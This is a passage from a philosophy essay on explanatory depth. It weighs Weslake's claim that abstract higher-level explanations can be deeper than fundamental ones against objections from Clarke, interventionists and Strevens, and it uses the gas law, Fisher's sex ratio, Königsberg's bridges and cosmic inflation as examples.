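The obvious countermove is to make the list longer. We could include arrangements of Newtonian molecules, arrangements of quantum molecules, and arrangements under every other mechanics that leads to the gas law. Clarke (2016), in *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, turns this idea into a general argument. His example is a piece of litmus paper that turned red when somebody dipped it into a solution. The higher-level explanation is that the solution was acidic, and a lower-level one is that it was a solution of hydrochloric acid. The argument runs as follows:

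1. Lower-level states fix higher-level states, and they do so with absolute necessity. For the sake of the example, Clarke supposes that it would be absurd for something to be a hydrochloric acid solution without being acidic.
2. We can therefore list every possible lower-level state that guarantees acidity, starting with hydrochloric acid and sulphuric acid and perhaps going on for ever. Let S be the state of being in one or another of these.
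3. It follows that, in every possible case, a solution is acidic if and only if it is in state S.
4. An ideal inquirer, with no limits on memory or attention, could grasp S and put it in place of "acidic" wherever that word appears in the higher-level explanation.
5. The new explanation refers only to lower-level states, so it is a lower-level explanation.
6. Since "acidic" and S apply to exactly the same possible solutions, the higher-level explanation is not more abstract than the new one.

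The argument doesn't depend on the litmus paper example, so if it works, every higher-level explanation has a lower-level counterpart that is just as abstract. Clarke calls such a pair "Kim-parallel", after the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, and claims that arguments from abstraction by ten philosophers, including Weslake, fail for this reason.

One could object to the last step because "acidic" is much easier to take in than an endless list of chemicals. Clarke replies with an example from algebra. Suppose that somebody heats a chamber of gas, the gas pushes a piston, and the energy inside the chamber goes up. We could explain this by saying that Q > W, where Q is the heat that went in and W is the work the gas did on the piston, or by saying that (√Q + √W)(√Q − √W) > 0. Most people understand the first formula much more easily, but the two are equivalent and would be equally obvious to a good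 enough mathematician. The simpler formula has an advantage only for people with limited abilities, and we are supposed to ignore those limits in the debate over autonomy.

Clarke criticises an inference that he finds in many defences of higher-level explanation. Philosophers show that a higher-level explanation is more abstract than a few chosen lower-level ones, and conclude that it is more abstract than every possible lower-level explanation. The disjunctions are counterexamples to that conclusion, though Clarke does not claim they show that there are no real higher-level patterns in the world.

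Weslake's reply about Newtonian and quantum gases does not answer Clarke's argument. Weslake was answering someone who lists only physically possible arrangements, while Clarke lists every possible lower-level state, including those of Newtonian gases. Weslake also cannot object that nobody could grasp an infinite list, because he was comparing explanations for someone with unlimited powers.

Weslake might deny the first step. A list of molecular positions and momenta does not by itself guarantee that the gas law holds, since the same molecules might behave differently under other laws. Clarke thinks that this reply replaces the usual defence of higher-level explanation with something closer to emergentism, on which higher-level states are partly independent of lower-level ones. In any case, the fundamentalist can repair the list by including the laws in it, so that it reads "this arrangement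 under Newtonian mechanics, or that arrangement under quantum mechanics", and so on. Weslake's best option is therefore to deny the fifth step and say that the repaired list is not an explanation in fundamental physics.

### Whether the list still counts as physics

Clarke points out that philosophers mean several different things by "lower-level", and his argument depends on which meaning they use. If a lower-level state is simply a more specific one, the argument fails. Light blue and dark blue are each more specific than blue, but "light blue or dark blue" is less specific than either. Similarly, a long disjunction of specific states may not be specific at all. But if a lower-level state is a state of very small things, the argument works, because joining descriptions of small things with "or" never produces a description of a large one. Clarke reads Weslake as committed to something like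 the definition based on size, although he says Weslake sometimes seems to have specificity in mind.

Weslake defined autonomy in terms of sciences, and physicists try to find the laws of the actual world. "Molecules obey Newtonian mechanics, or quantum mechanics, or some other mechanics that leads to the gas law" is true, but it is much weaker than the claim physicists have good evidence for, so no physicist would offer it as a fundamental law.

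The disjunction also lacks the range that made the fundamental laws so deep. Every mechanics on the list implies that the nitrogen's pressure would have been about 33,300 pascals at 75 litres. But Newtonian and quantum mechanics give answers about the electrons in copper that differ by a factor of a hundred, so the disjunction gives no answer. Nor can we use it to work out what would have happened if one nitrogen molecule had started a little to the left, because that depends on which mechanics is true. We can still use it to answer roughly the same questions about the gas that the gas law already answered.

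So the fundamentalist can match the gas law's abstraction, but only by giving up most of the scope and invariance of the fundamental laws, which is the same trade that Weslake thinks the higher-level sciences make. The argument about the four-particle machine looked worse for Weslake because the fundamentalist could keep the whole 16-line rule in the disjunctive explanation, which is not possible with the longer list.

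A fundamentalist might answer that we can use quantum mechanics with the exact arrangement when we want invariance, and the long disjunction when we want abstraction. Both explanations refer only to molecules and the laws they obey, so we never need the concept of temperature. If "fundamental" just means "in terms of the smallest things", this answer succeeds, and autonomy is false.

But it is hard to see the long disjunction as a rival to the gas law explanation. The only way to decide which kinds of mechanics belong on the list seems to be to check whether they lead to the gas law, since they have nothing else in common. Clarke could say that this is irrelevant, because he thinks the understanding we get from an explanation depends only on its content and how we process it, not on how somebody came up with it. By that standard, though, the disjunction and the gas law explanation seem to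 be the same explanation written differently, because they apply to the same possible gases and so give an ideal inquirer the same understanding.

Weslake can defend the claim that the gas law explanation is more abstract than any explanation that relies on the actual fundamental laws. This is a substantial claim about gases, and it still counts as autonomy in his sense. But it does not show that someone who spoke only of molecules, including molecules under laws that do not actually hold, would have to miss anything.

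### How close the explanans can get to the explanandum

If applying to more possible systems always made an explanation more abstract, and we wanted as much abstraction as possible, we would end up explaining the pressure by the pressure itself. Let O be the set of all logically possible systems in which the explanandum is true. An explanation that guarantees the explanandum can apply only to systems in O, so S(E), the set of systems it applies to, can never be larger than O. The most abstract explanation would apply to every system in O, which would make it equivalent to the explanandum.

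We can get most of the way there without any disjunctions. The gas law makes the pressure depend only on the amount of gas and the ratio of temperature to volume:

P = nR × (T/V)

So instead of citing 300 kelvin and 50 litres, we could say just that there is one mole and that T/V is 6 kelvin per litre. This explanation uses the same law and still gives 49,900 pascals. It also applies to a mole of gas at 360 kelvin in 60 litres, and to one at 600 kelvin in 100 litres, so it is more abstract than Weslake's. If we combine the amount of gas with the ratio, we need only a single number, nT/V, which is 6 mole-kelvins per litre. It also covers two moles at 300 kelvin in 100 litres. But we can get the pressure from this number just by multiplying by a constant, so the explanans has become little more than the pressure in different units.

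The statement is not quite a tautology, because the gas law is an empirical discovery and there could have been gases that disobeyed it. We could make it one by adding "or" clauses for gases that reach the same pressure under some other law.

The rule against redundancy seems to favour this move. Given one mole of gas and a temperature-to-volume ratio of 6 kelvin per litre, the separate values of temperature and volume make no further difference to the pressure. If the positions of the molecules are redundant given the temperature and volume, the temperature and volume are redundant given the ratio, by the same reasoning.

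One way to avoid explaining the pressure by itself is to require that the explanans and the explanandum be distinct. Franklin-Hall calls two variables distinct if their values can occur in any combination without a logical or metaphysical contradiction. She uses the idea to compare different causes of one event, but we could also apply it to a cause and its effect. The requirement would still allow the single number nT/V as an explanans, since a gas could have had the same value of nT/V and a different pressure if the gas law had been false.

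Interventionists have a better reply, similar to Blanchard's about the pigeon and its combined causes. Consider two gases, one at 300 kelvin in 50 litres and the other at 360 kelvin in 60 litres. They have the same pressure. But if each is expanded to 75 litres at a fixed temperature, the pressure falls to about 33,300 pascals in the cooler gas and 39,900 in the warmer one. We can work this out if we know the temperature, but not if we know only the ratio of temperature to volume. Merging the two variables therefore leaves us unable to predict the effect of an ordinary intervention, changing the volume while keeping the temperature fixed.

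This reply explains what is wrong with citing only the ratio, but it does so in terms of invariance. Abstraction alone gives us no reason to stop at temperature and volume. The same reply also seems to count against stopping there, because we lose answers about individual molecules when we replace them with a temperature and a volume. Weslake has to say that losing those answers is worthwhile but losing the separate effects of temperature and volume is not.

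That judgment seems correct, but the obvious reason for it is that people can use heaters and pistons and care about the results, while nobody can move one chosen molecule. Weslake can accept this reason because he allows context to decide which dimension of depth matters. A fundamentalist would say that this reason concerns our interests and abilities, which were not supposed to affect which explanation is deeper.

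## Scientific explanations that leave out causal detail

A reader who does not prefer the gas law needs another reason to count abstraction as explanatory. Weslake looks for one in explanations that omit most of the causes but that scientists already value. He opposes a view he attributes to David Lewis, that omitting causes can make an explanation more convenient but never better. To support him, an example should be one where scientists prefer the sparser explanation for more than its convenience and where no rival account justifies that preference equally well.

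### Chemistry, chance, idealization and steel

The chemist Roald Hoffmann claims that rough qualitative models give chemists a kind of understanding that precise computational models do not. For example, a chemist might explain why benzene is so stable by saying that it is a flat ring with six shared electrons, and that flat rings with two, six or ten shared electrons are unusually stable. A computer could calculate benzene's energy to several decimal places. Weslake thinks abstraction justifies Hoffmann's claim without appealing to simplicity. But the claim is about what helps chemists understand, and a fundamentalist can reply that chemists cannot follow the calculation.

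Scientists also sometimes prefer an explanation that gives only the probability of an event to one that shows the event was certain to happen. Biologists explain the spread of a gene variant by its fitness, which is roughly how many offspring its carriers can expect, although a full causal history of every birth and death might show that the spread was certain. The philosopher Clark Glymour observed that scientists will give up a little accuracy to gain unity, and Weslake thinks abstraction explains why. However, nobody has such a history for a wild population, so biologists have never had to choose between it and an explanation based on fitness.

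Idealized models describe things in ways that scientists know to be false, such as treating a population as infinite. According to Weslake, these models often gain abstraction by giving up accuracy, while losing very little invariance. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, under which an explanation applies to a system only if its generalization holds there. A generalization about infinite populations does not strictly hold in any real one, and even the ideal gas law is slightly false of every real gas. He therefore has to count a generalization as holding when it is close enough to true, which requires someone to decide how close is enough.

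According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens thinks the false parts of a good idealized model concern only factors that make no difference to the outcome, so they do not make the explanation worse and also help us see which factors we can ignore. Weslake holds that omitting even factors that do make a difference can sometimes improve an explanation.

His last brief example is a stiff steel ribbon that buckles under a gradually increasing load. We might want to know exactly how this ribbon buckled, but usually we want to know why ribbons like it buckle, and the answer has to cover all of them. This is true, but it changes what is being explained, so it does not show that the general answer is a deeper explanation of why this particular ribbon buckled.

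### Fisher's sex ratio

Many animal species have about as many males as females, even when a few males father most of the young. Darwin found the problem so intricate that he left its solution for the future. In 1930, the biologist R. A. Fisher gave what is now the standard answer.

Suppose a population has 100 males and 300 females, who have 1,200 young between them. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average 12 young each and the females only 4. This matters to the parents of those 400 adults, because a son will give them three times as many grandchildren as a daughter. If there had been 200 males and 200 females, each would have averaged 6. The table shows how many grandchildren a parent of four could expect:

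| The parent's young | With three females per male | With equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One son, three daughters | 24 | 24 |
| Two sons, two daughters | 32 | 24 |
| Four sons | 48 | 24 |

If genes influence the mix of sons and daughters, the genes of parents who have more sons will spread, and males will become more common. As they do, the advantage of having sons shrinks, and it disappears when the numbers are equal. If males outnumber females, having daughters becomes an advantage for the same reason, so the ratio returns to one to one from either side.

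This version follows *Extraordinary sex ratios*, which leaves out parental care. Fisher himself concluded, in a passage quoted in the University of British Columbia's *Sex ratio theory*, that parents' total expenditure on each sex will become equal. Suppose a son takes twice as much expenditure to raise as a daughter, and the population has 100 males, 200 females and 600 young. The males average 6 young and the females 3. With the same expenditure, a parent can raise either one son or two daughters, and either choice brings six grandchildren, so the population stays at two females per male.

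Fisher's explanation omits the starting sex ratio, which animals mated and which conceptions produced males. It applies to a population that began with three females per male and to one that began with five males per female, while a complete history applies only to populations with exactly that history. Weslake therefore counts Fisher's explanation as more abstract. Sober, who brought the example to philosophers' attention in 1983, claimed that explanations of this kind are not causal because they do not describe the actual process that led to the outcome.

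Interventionists disagree with Sober. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take the question to be why the population has this equilibrium rather than another, and they answer that it depends on how much parents invest in each sex. If each son required twice as much investment as a daughter, the equilibrium would move to two females per male. On this view, parental investment is a cause of the sex ratio, though a rather abstract one.

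This seems to be the better account of why Fisher's argument is explanatory. Suppose biologists knew that populations return to a one-to-one sex ratio from any starting ratio, but had no idea what would lead to a different equilibrium. They would know that the outcome depends little on the starting point, but they would still be looking for an explanation.

As with the gas, the interventionist account gives us no reason to rank Fisher's explanation above a complete physical history and the laws governing it. Abstraction gives us one, but only if we already think Fisher's explanation is better.

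### The square peg

A one-inch square peg has a diagonal of √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41 inches, so its corners catch on the rim of a round hole one inch across. A rigid square peg pushed straight at a round hole goes through only if its diagonal, which is √2 times its side, is no greater than the diameter of the hole. For a one-inch hole, the side can be at most about 0.71 inches.

An interventionist can explain the appeal of this explanation as well as Weslake can. We can work out from the geometry that the peg would have gone through if someone had shaved it down to 0.7 inches or widened the hole to 1.42 inches. We also know that rigidity matters, since a rubber peg might have squeezed through.

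Abstraction adds only independence from the actual laws of nature, which Weslake values. It is hard to see how this helps us understand why the peg stuck, unless we had mistakenly thought that those laws mattered. In *Explanatory Abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2019) argue about abstract explanations in general that learning what an outcome does not depend on seems explanatory only when it corrects a mistaken belief about what it does depend on.

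### The bridges of Königsberg

In the eighteenth century, the city of Königsberg had seven bridges linking four land masses. The puzzle was to find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once and ended where it began.

| Land mass | Where its bridges lead | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Central island | two to the north bank, two to the south bank, one to the eastern land | 5 |
| North bank | two to the island, one to the eastern land | 3 |
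| South bank | two to the island, one to the eastern land | 3 |
| Eastern land | one to each of the others | 3 |

Leonhard Euler showed that there is no such walk. Whenever we pass through a land mass, we use one bridge to arrive and another to leave, so a round tour requires it to have an even number of bridges. The starting point also needs an even number, because we leave it at the beginning and return to it at the end. In Königsberg, every land mass has an odd number of bridges, so no round tour is possible. If the bridges connect all the land masses, an even number at each one also guarantees a tour.

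We can use this rule to work out what would have made a tour possible. A new bridge adds one to the count at each end. If the city had built one bridge between the two banks and another between the island and the eastern land, the counts would have been 6, 4, 4 and 4, all even.

The philosopher Christopher Pincock pointed out that Euler's explanation would still work if the bridges turned to gold, and he thinks it is powerful because it ignores such physical details. Marc Lange thinks it explains by showing that the tour is impossible in a stronger sense than the laws of physics could make it. Jansson and Saatsi disagree with both. They argue that the explanation works because it shows that the impossibility depends on the number of bridges at each land mass.

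They support this by imagining advisers to the king of Königsberg who know no graph theory. The advisers examine all of the several hundred ways to connect four land masses with at most two bridges between any pair. They find that a round tour is possible in exactly those arrangements where every land mass has an even number of bridges. This finding gives a shallow explanation of why Königsberg has no tour. It ignores the material of the bridges and the laws of physics as completely as Euler's explanation does, so ignoring them cannot be what makes Euler's deeper.

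That is a good argument against Pincock and Lange, but it does not refute Weslake. The advisers' explanation is also less abstract in his sense, because it applies only to cities with four land masses and few bridges. Euler's explanation applies to more possible cities and answers more w-questions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these makes it deeper.

Another of Jansson and Saatsi's examples shows that an explanation can become deeper without becoming more abstract, as Weslake would accept. A mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. If we know only that 23 is not divisible by three and that 24 is, our explanation of her failure is thin. We can explain it much better if we know that only multiples of three will work. The better explanation is no more abstract, because the facts of arithmetic hold in every logically possible case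 and so both explanations apply to exactly the same ones, those with 23 things to divide among three children.

To show that abstraction matters too, Weslake needs an explanation that answers at least as many w-questions as another but is less abstract and seems shallower. The bridges of Königsberg can provide an example. Seven bridges can be crossed in 5,040 orders, and a computer can quickly check that none of them makes a tour. The same program could check any other arrangement of bridges for a tour. But an explanation that cites the exact arrangement and the result of this search applies only to that arrangement, and it seems much worse than Euler's.

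Of the three cases, this seems the most favourable to Weslake, because we can have both explanations, which we never could with the gas. But there are other ways to explain the preference. A fundamentalist can say that we like Euler's reasoning because we can follow it, whereas we see no pattern in 5,040 failures. Woodward could say that the program determines whether each arrangement has a tour without showing how this depends on the bridges.

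Extending the interventionist account to Königsberg also requires changing it. Interventionists designed it for causes, but adding the right bridges does not cause a tour to become possible in the way that moving a piston causes a change in pressure. Jansson and Saatsi therefore replace the causal notion of an intervention with the looser requirement that changing the explanans must change the explanandum and that the dependence must run in the right direction. They argue that it does here because the arrangement of the bridges determines whether there is a tour, but many arrangements are compatible with either answer.

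This works for the exact arrangement but not for the feature that Euler's rule cites. In a connected city, if some land mass has an odd number of bridges, there is no round tour, and if there is no round tour, some land mass has an odd number of bridges. They need a further reason to say that the odd numbers explain the lack of a tour and not the other way round.

### Depth in cosmology

Weslake mentions one more equilibrium explanation, from cosmology. Space appears to be flat, meaning Euclid's geometry holds on the largest scales. Whether it is flat depends on Ω, the density of the universe divided by the density that would make it exactly flat. Measurements put today's value of Ω within about 0.003 of 1.

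In the big bang model of the early 1970s, any departure from Ω = 1 grows with time, so Ω must have started out extraordinarily close to 1. According to inflation theory, the early universe went through a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, which shrinks the departure. If distances grow by some factor, the departure falls by the square of that factor. Inflation would therefore have led to a flat universe from a wide range of starting densities.

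Azhar and Loeb (2019), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, treat this as a difference in depth and propose a way to measure it. For each parameter of a model, they compare the range of values it could have had with the range that would still give the observed result:

G = log₁₀(possible range / range that gives the observed result)
D = 1 / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂)…(1 + Gₙ)]

The depth, D, is 1 if the result is completely insensitive to the parameters and approaches 0 as the result becomes more finely tuned.

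For example, suppose Ω could have started anywhere between 0 and 10, and the big bang model starts 10⁻³⁴ seconds after the beginning. By their equations, Ω must then have been within about 5 × 10⁻⁵³ of 1, which makes G about 53 and D about 0.02. If inflation ended at that moment, after distances had grown by a factor of e⁶⁰ (about 10²⁶), Ω could have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.2 before inflation. This makes G about 0.6 and D about 0.63.

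This is a harder case for Jansson and Saatsi than the bridges. The big bang model shows exactly how today's flatness depends on the starting density. Inflation nearly removes that dependence, yet many cosmologists think it gives the deeper explanation, and they seem to value the independence itself. An interventionist can reply that flatness now depends on how long inflation lasted. With growth of only e⁵⁰, for example, Ω would have had to start within about one part in a billion of 1. But this reply does not explain why depending on a finely tuned starting density should count against the older model.

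However, Weslake's ordering does not favour inflation either. A universe that started almost perfectly flat and never inflated fits the big bang explanation but not the inflationary one, and many other possible universes fit only the inflationary one. Neither explanation applies to every system that the other does, so neither is more abstract. The two models also give incompatible accounts of what happened, whereas Fisher's explanation and a complete history can both be true of the same population.

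Azhar and Loeb can rank the models because they use a numerical measure, which Weslake doubted anyone could justify. They acknowledge that choosing the range of possible values is sometimes partly subjective. If Ω could have started anywhere up to a million, the depth of the inflationary explanation in the example would fall from 0.63 to about 0.15, still well above the older model's. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) also credits inflation with a depth that the big bang model lacks, but distinguishes Hitchcock and Woodward's "causal depth" from a broader kind of explanatory depth.

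Wolf and Thébault (2022), in *Explanatory Depth in Primordial Cosmology*, compare inflation with models in which the universe contracted slowly and then bounced into its present expansion. Slow contraction also flattens space, because the region an observer can see shrinks faster than the universe does. Bouncing models therefore share inflation's advantage over the older big bang model. To compare the two, Wolf and Thébault add two further dimensions of depth:

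- **Dynamical fine-tuning:** an explanation is deeper if it would survive more changes to the equations that describe how the universe evolves. Bouncing models do worse here, because they have difficulty avoiding instabilities.
- **Autonomy:** an explanation is deeper if it does not depend on specific assumptions about physics at very different scales. Inflation generally does worse here, because it may have stretched the ripples we see in the microwave background from lengths too small for any established theory.

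Some inflationary models avoid the problem of tiny lengths, but only by having finely tuned dynamics.

Wolf and Thébault take part of their idea of autonomy from Weslake. Their autonomy concerns how many microscopic structures could underlie one type of system, whereas they take his abstraction to concern how many types of system an explanation covers. They regard all three dimensions of depth as epistemic virtues because, in each case, a deeper explanation would hold in a wider range of possible circumstances. They do not say whether inflation or a bounce is deeper overall, but they suggest that cosmologists who weigh the dimensions differently disagree about which strategy for building future models is likely to be most fruitful.

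## Whether applying to other systems deepens the explanation of this one

The gas law, Fisher's argument and inflation are attractive partly because each would still explain the outcome if conditions had been different. "Different conditions" can mean that the molecules in this cylinder started in another arrangement, or that another gas somewhere else has the same temperature and volume. Weslake counts both as possible systems to which the explanation applies, but it is harder to see why the other gas should matter. If we want to know why the pressure in this cylinder is 49,900 pascals, an explanation does not obviously get better because it would also work for a different cylinder, let alone for one in a world with different laws.

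### Two neural circuits

Hitchcock and Woodward think the generality that makes an explanation deeper concerns other properties the same object might have had. They think earlier philosophers failed to explain depth because they relied on "the wrong sort of generality", which concerns other objects. By this standard, a formula for a plant's height gives a deeper explanation if it stays correct when we give that plant much more water, but not if it holds for more plants.

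They illustrate this with the two neural circuits that were a problem for Kitcher. One is found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in only one species of snail. The generalizations about each might still hold under exactly the same changes to the neurons, in which case neither explanation is deeper.

This seems right. If every animal with the common circuit died except for one snail, we would understand that snail's circuit as well as we did before. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation, Lauren Ross and James Woodward describe the opposite change, in which biologists discover the rare circuit in many other kinds of animal. The biologists would learn something about those animals, but nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on.

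Weslake agrees that it does not matter how common a circuit is, because he counts only possible cases. He presumes that the two circuits are equally abstract, but strictly speaking, his ordering does not rank them at all, because an animal could have either circuit without the other.

### Fodor's Martians

Weslake counts only possible cases, to avoid saying that an explanation gets deeper whenever there are more things for it to explain. But Ross and Woodward argue that possible cases are no more relevant than actual ones, since neither kind adds information about what the outcome depends on. They name Weslake as someone who mistakes wider scope for greater depth.

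They also mention Jerry Fodor's defence of folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Fodor valued its generalizations partly because they would also apply to any Martians whose minds were organized like ours. Martians are a standard example in this debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that pain might be one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot.

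Suppose Ann takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Astronauts then discover Martians who have no neurons but also act on their beliefs and desires. The discovery would not help us understand Ann's action any better. Weslake can accept this, because such Martians were always possible, so the explanation was already just as abstract. But if discovering actual Martians would add nothing to our explanation of Ann's action, it is hard to see how their mere possibility could have added anything.

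Weslake might answer that we learn something about Ann from the Martians. If creatures without neurons can act on beliefs and desires, then perhaps Ann would still have taken the umbrella if surgeons had replaced her neurons with artificial parts that did the same job. If so, her action did not depend on what her brain is made of. An interventionist can agree that this is worth knowing, because it answers a w-question about Ann. But that fact is about Ann, and it would be just as informative if no explanation of her action applied to anyone else.

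Actual Martians could still be useful as evidence, though merely possible ones could not. In Clarke's example of learning about one object from another, if we know that an iron surface exposed to oxygen would rust if it were damp, we can reasonably infer that a damp iron surface would rust if it were exposed to oxygen. Such inferences are not always safe. Even if everyone in some part of the Himalayas would give to charity after receiving a million dollars, an existing millionaire might not become generous by moving there. Similarly, Martians who behaved like us would be good but inconclusive evidence that Ann could do without neurons.

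### Explaining more cases and explaining one case better

Clarke distinguishes two ways generality might be valuable. It is an extrinsic virtue if it lets us explain more cases, and an intrinsic virtue if it improves our understanding of a given case.

He returns to Eve, who hallucinated after taking mescaline. Suppose one generalization gives the dose needed to make any mammal hallucinate, depending on its species, sex and body mass, while another covers only humans. We can also use the first to explain why Mojo the monkey hallucinated. This is an extrinsic virtue, and nobody would dispute it. It is much less clear that we understand Eve's hallucinations better because we can also explain Mojo's.

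A generalization can also cover a wider range of doses. Suppose one is correct only for doses up to 1 milligram and between 5,000 and 5,001 milligrams, while another is correct for every dose. We learn more from the second about what would have happened to Eve, so interventionists count this kind of generality as an intrinsic virtue. Clarke complains that philosophers often use "scope" for both kinds of generality.

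He finds it unclear whether Weslake takes abstraction to be an extrinsic or an intrinsic virtue. An extrinsic virtue would help Weslake very little. A fundamentalist can admit that we can reuse the gas law explanation unchanged for another mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 50 litres, whereas the molecular explanation would need a new list of positions and momenta. Reusing an explanation saves work, but that makes no difference to a calculator of unlimited speed. So Weslake needs abstraction to be an intrinsic virtue.

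Clarke considers several arguments that an explanation of one system is deeper if it also applies to others. One comes from Kitcher's view that we understand an event by fitting it into a broad pattern, but Weslake says he values generality for a different reason. Another comes from a 1997 paper by Fodor. When we have seen many black ravens and infer that the next one will be black, Fodor thinks our inference rests on a law that has to cover all the ravens about which we can reasonably make the inference. If every explanation needs a law, every explanation needs a generalization broad enough to support such inferences. Clarke points out that this would not show that an explanation keeps improving as its generalization gets broader. Interventionists would also deny that every explanation needs a law.

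Clarke's own argument concerns short explanations, which suggest a generalization without stating it. "Eve took 2,500 milligrams" suggests only that this dose made her hallucinate and that she would not have hallucinated without mescaline. "Eve took over 1,000 milligrams" suggests where the threshold is, so it answers more w-questions. Extra detail can also mislead. Saying that Eve hallucinated because she took over 1,000 milligrams and is a lawyer suggests that her profession contributed.

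These are good reasons to leave details out of a short explanation, but they do not apply to the explanations that Weslake compares. Once we have stated the threshold, adding that Eve took 2,500 milligrams does no harm. The molecular explanation of the gas includes the laws of mechanics, so we do not have to guess which details mattered.

Clarke recognizes this limit in another example. Two epidemiologists want to explain why over a million people in a society carried the herpes virus in 1990. One traces the chain of infections that led to each carrier. The other starts from the fact that there were over 900,000 carriers in 1989, and uses an equation that takes account of the network of sexual relationships and the low use of condoms. The claim that over 900,000 people carried the virus is more modest than a list of their names. But Clarke questions whether this modesty matters, because the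 first epidemiologist has stated her generalizations explicitly.

### Breadth and guidance

We may get further by asking what is valuable about an explanation that holds up when conditions change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that stability, in Woodward's sense of holding under many background conditions, combines two virtues:

- **Breadth:** one generalization is broader than another if it holds in all the same background conditions and in some others. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, by causing a blood clot (thrombosis). Smoking and birth control pills can also cause clots. "Thrombosis causes embolisms" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms".
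- **Guidance:** one generalization is more guiding than another if it states a condition that the other needs but leaves out. High cholesterol causes heart disease only when the cholesterol is of the low-density kind. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers the same cases of heart disease as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it tells us which patients are at risk.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's measure captures only guidance. Suppose Jane's pregnancy caused a clot, which caused an embolism. We can explain the embolism by citing either the pregnancy or the clot, and each explanation lets us say what would have happened without the cause it cites. Neither answers all the questions that the other does, so the measure doesn't rank them. They think the explanation citing the clot is better because of its breadth.

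This is encouraging for Weslake, because breadth is very similar to abstraction. If pregnancy causes embolisms only by causing clots, then clots explain every embolism that pregnancy explains, and some that it doesn't. But an explanation that cites both the pregnancy and the clot seems better than either alone, because it gives more of the causal history and answers both questions, even though it applies to fewer patients than the clot explanation does.

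Guidance is less promising for Weslake because we usually gain it by adding detail. For example, one neuron signals another by releasing molecules that cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the other side. Someone who knows these steps can tell that the signal will fail if a drug already occupies the receptors. Knowing only that one neuron signals the other is not enough to tell this.

Even breadth, as Blanchard and colleagues define it, does not favour the gas law. They point out that a law without exceptions is both as broad and as guiding as possible, because it never fails and so has no conditions to leave out. If the fundamental laws have no exceptions, no other generalization can be broader. The gas law explanation is broader only when we count the values it cites along with the law itself.

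One of the two reasons Blanchard and colleagues give for valuing breadth is practical. A doctor can apply "thrombosis causes embolisms" to any patient with a clot, without first finding out how the clot formed. This is useful to someone who wants to reduce embolisms in the whole population, but someone designing a test for pregnant women needs guidance about when pregnancy leads to embolisms. In Clarke's terms, breadth's usefulness for other patients is extrinsic.

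Their other reason is that a broad explanation shows the outcome was in some respect bound to happen, even with different details. This is a fact about the outcome we are explaining, so it could make breadth an intrinsic virtue.

Weslake would have to give up his criticism of Jackson and Pettit to say that the gas law explanation is deeper because it shows that the pressure was bound to occur. He has already argued that the fundamental explanation contains all such information.

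His criticism covers only physically possible changes, so it leaves out changes to the laws themselves. If the gas had obeyed Newtonian mechanics instead of quantum mechanics, its pressure would have been almost the same. We cannot get this modal information about our gas from the laws of quantum mechanics or from PV = nRT. The gas law explanation does apply to Newtonian gases, but to find that out we have to derive the gas law from Newtonian mechanics.

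### Why Strevens values generality

Michael Strevens values generality for a reason that does not depend on other systems. In *Depth* (2011), a summary of his book of the same name, he says that a good explanation includes only the causal factors that make a difference to whether the event occurs. To find these factors, we start with a description of the causes detailed enough to guarantee the event. We then remove or weaken each part as far as we can while what is left still guarantees the event.

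Suppose a 412-gram rock breaks a window. Its exact weight affects the pattern of the cracks, but any rock of more than 200 grams at that speed would have broken the glass. We can therefore replace "412 grams" with "more than 200 grams" in the explanation. We make this change because the other 212 grams made no difference to whether this window broke, not because the new explanation also applies to other windows and rocks.

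A difference-making account can answer the objection about other systems directly, because it treats an explanation's generality as a sign that the explanation leaves out things that did not matter to this event. A fundamentalist could still say that including the exact weight does no harm, but the dispute would then be about this window. Weslake can't give this answer, because he deliberately separates abstraction from difference-making. He sees the separation as an advantage, since his account then requires fewer assumptions, but it also removes the connection between an explanation's generality and the event it explains.

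Strevens also limits how general an explanation should be. A sonic boom can break a window too, so "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" would still guarantee the break. To exclude such combinations, he requires cohesion, which means that the processes an explanation covers have to be close to one another in their underlying physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this condition is stricter than Weslake took it to be. Strevens looks for the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, according to a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

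Cohesion and abstraction can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose some gases obey Newtonian mechanics and others a very different mechanics, but the same thermodynamic laws hold for all of them. For Weslake, this variety makes the thermodynamic explanation deeper than one that uses either mechanics. Ross and Woodward suggest that if both kinds of gas actually existed, Strevens would presumably say that the thermodynamic generalizations lacked cohesion. It is less clear what he would say about merely possible gases, since he uses fundamental physics to decide which processes are close to one another, and these gases would break its laws.

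The disagreement also affects real science. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, change over time:

dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = cxy − dy

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, prey multiply at rate a and predators die off at rate d, while b and c measure how much their meetings harm the prey and benefit the predators. Ecologists can use the same equations, with different constants, for zebras and lions or for flies and spiders. A lion chasing a zebra and a spider trapping a fly are very different physical processes, so Strevens thinks the equations alone do not explain very deeply. He allows ecologists to put the details into a "framework", taking for granted that the predators catch their prey somehow, but he thinks the explanation would be deeper if it included those details. Potochnik objects that ecologists seem happy with the equations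 as they are.

Weslake can agree with the ecologists more easily than Strevens can. But Strevens seems to be right that there is something left to explain when very different systems behave alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Ross and Woodward agree that such an explanation is incomplete until we know why the similarity occurs. Physicists have found the reason in some cases. For example, magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism behave much like fluids near the point at which liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Renormalization methods show that this behaviour depends on features both systems share, such as their symmetry and number of dimensions. We learn more from this than from knowing only that one generalization applies to both.

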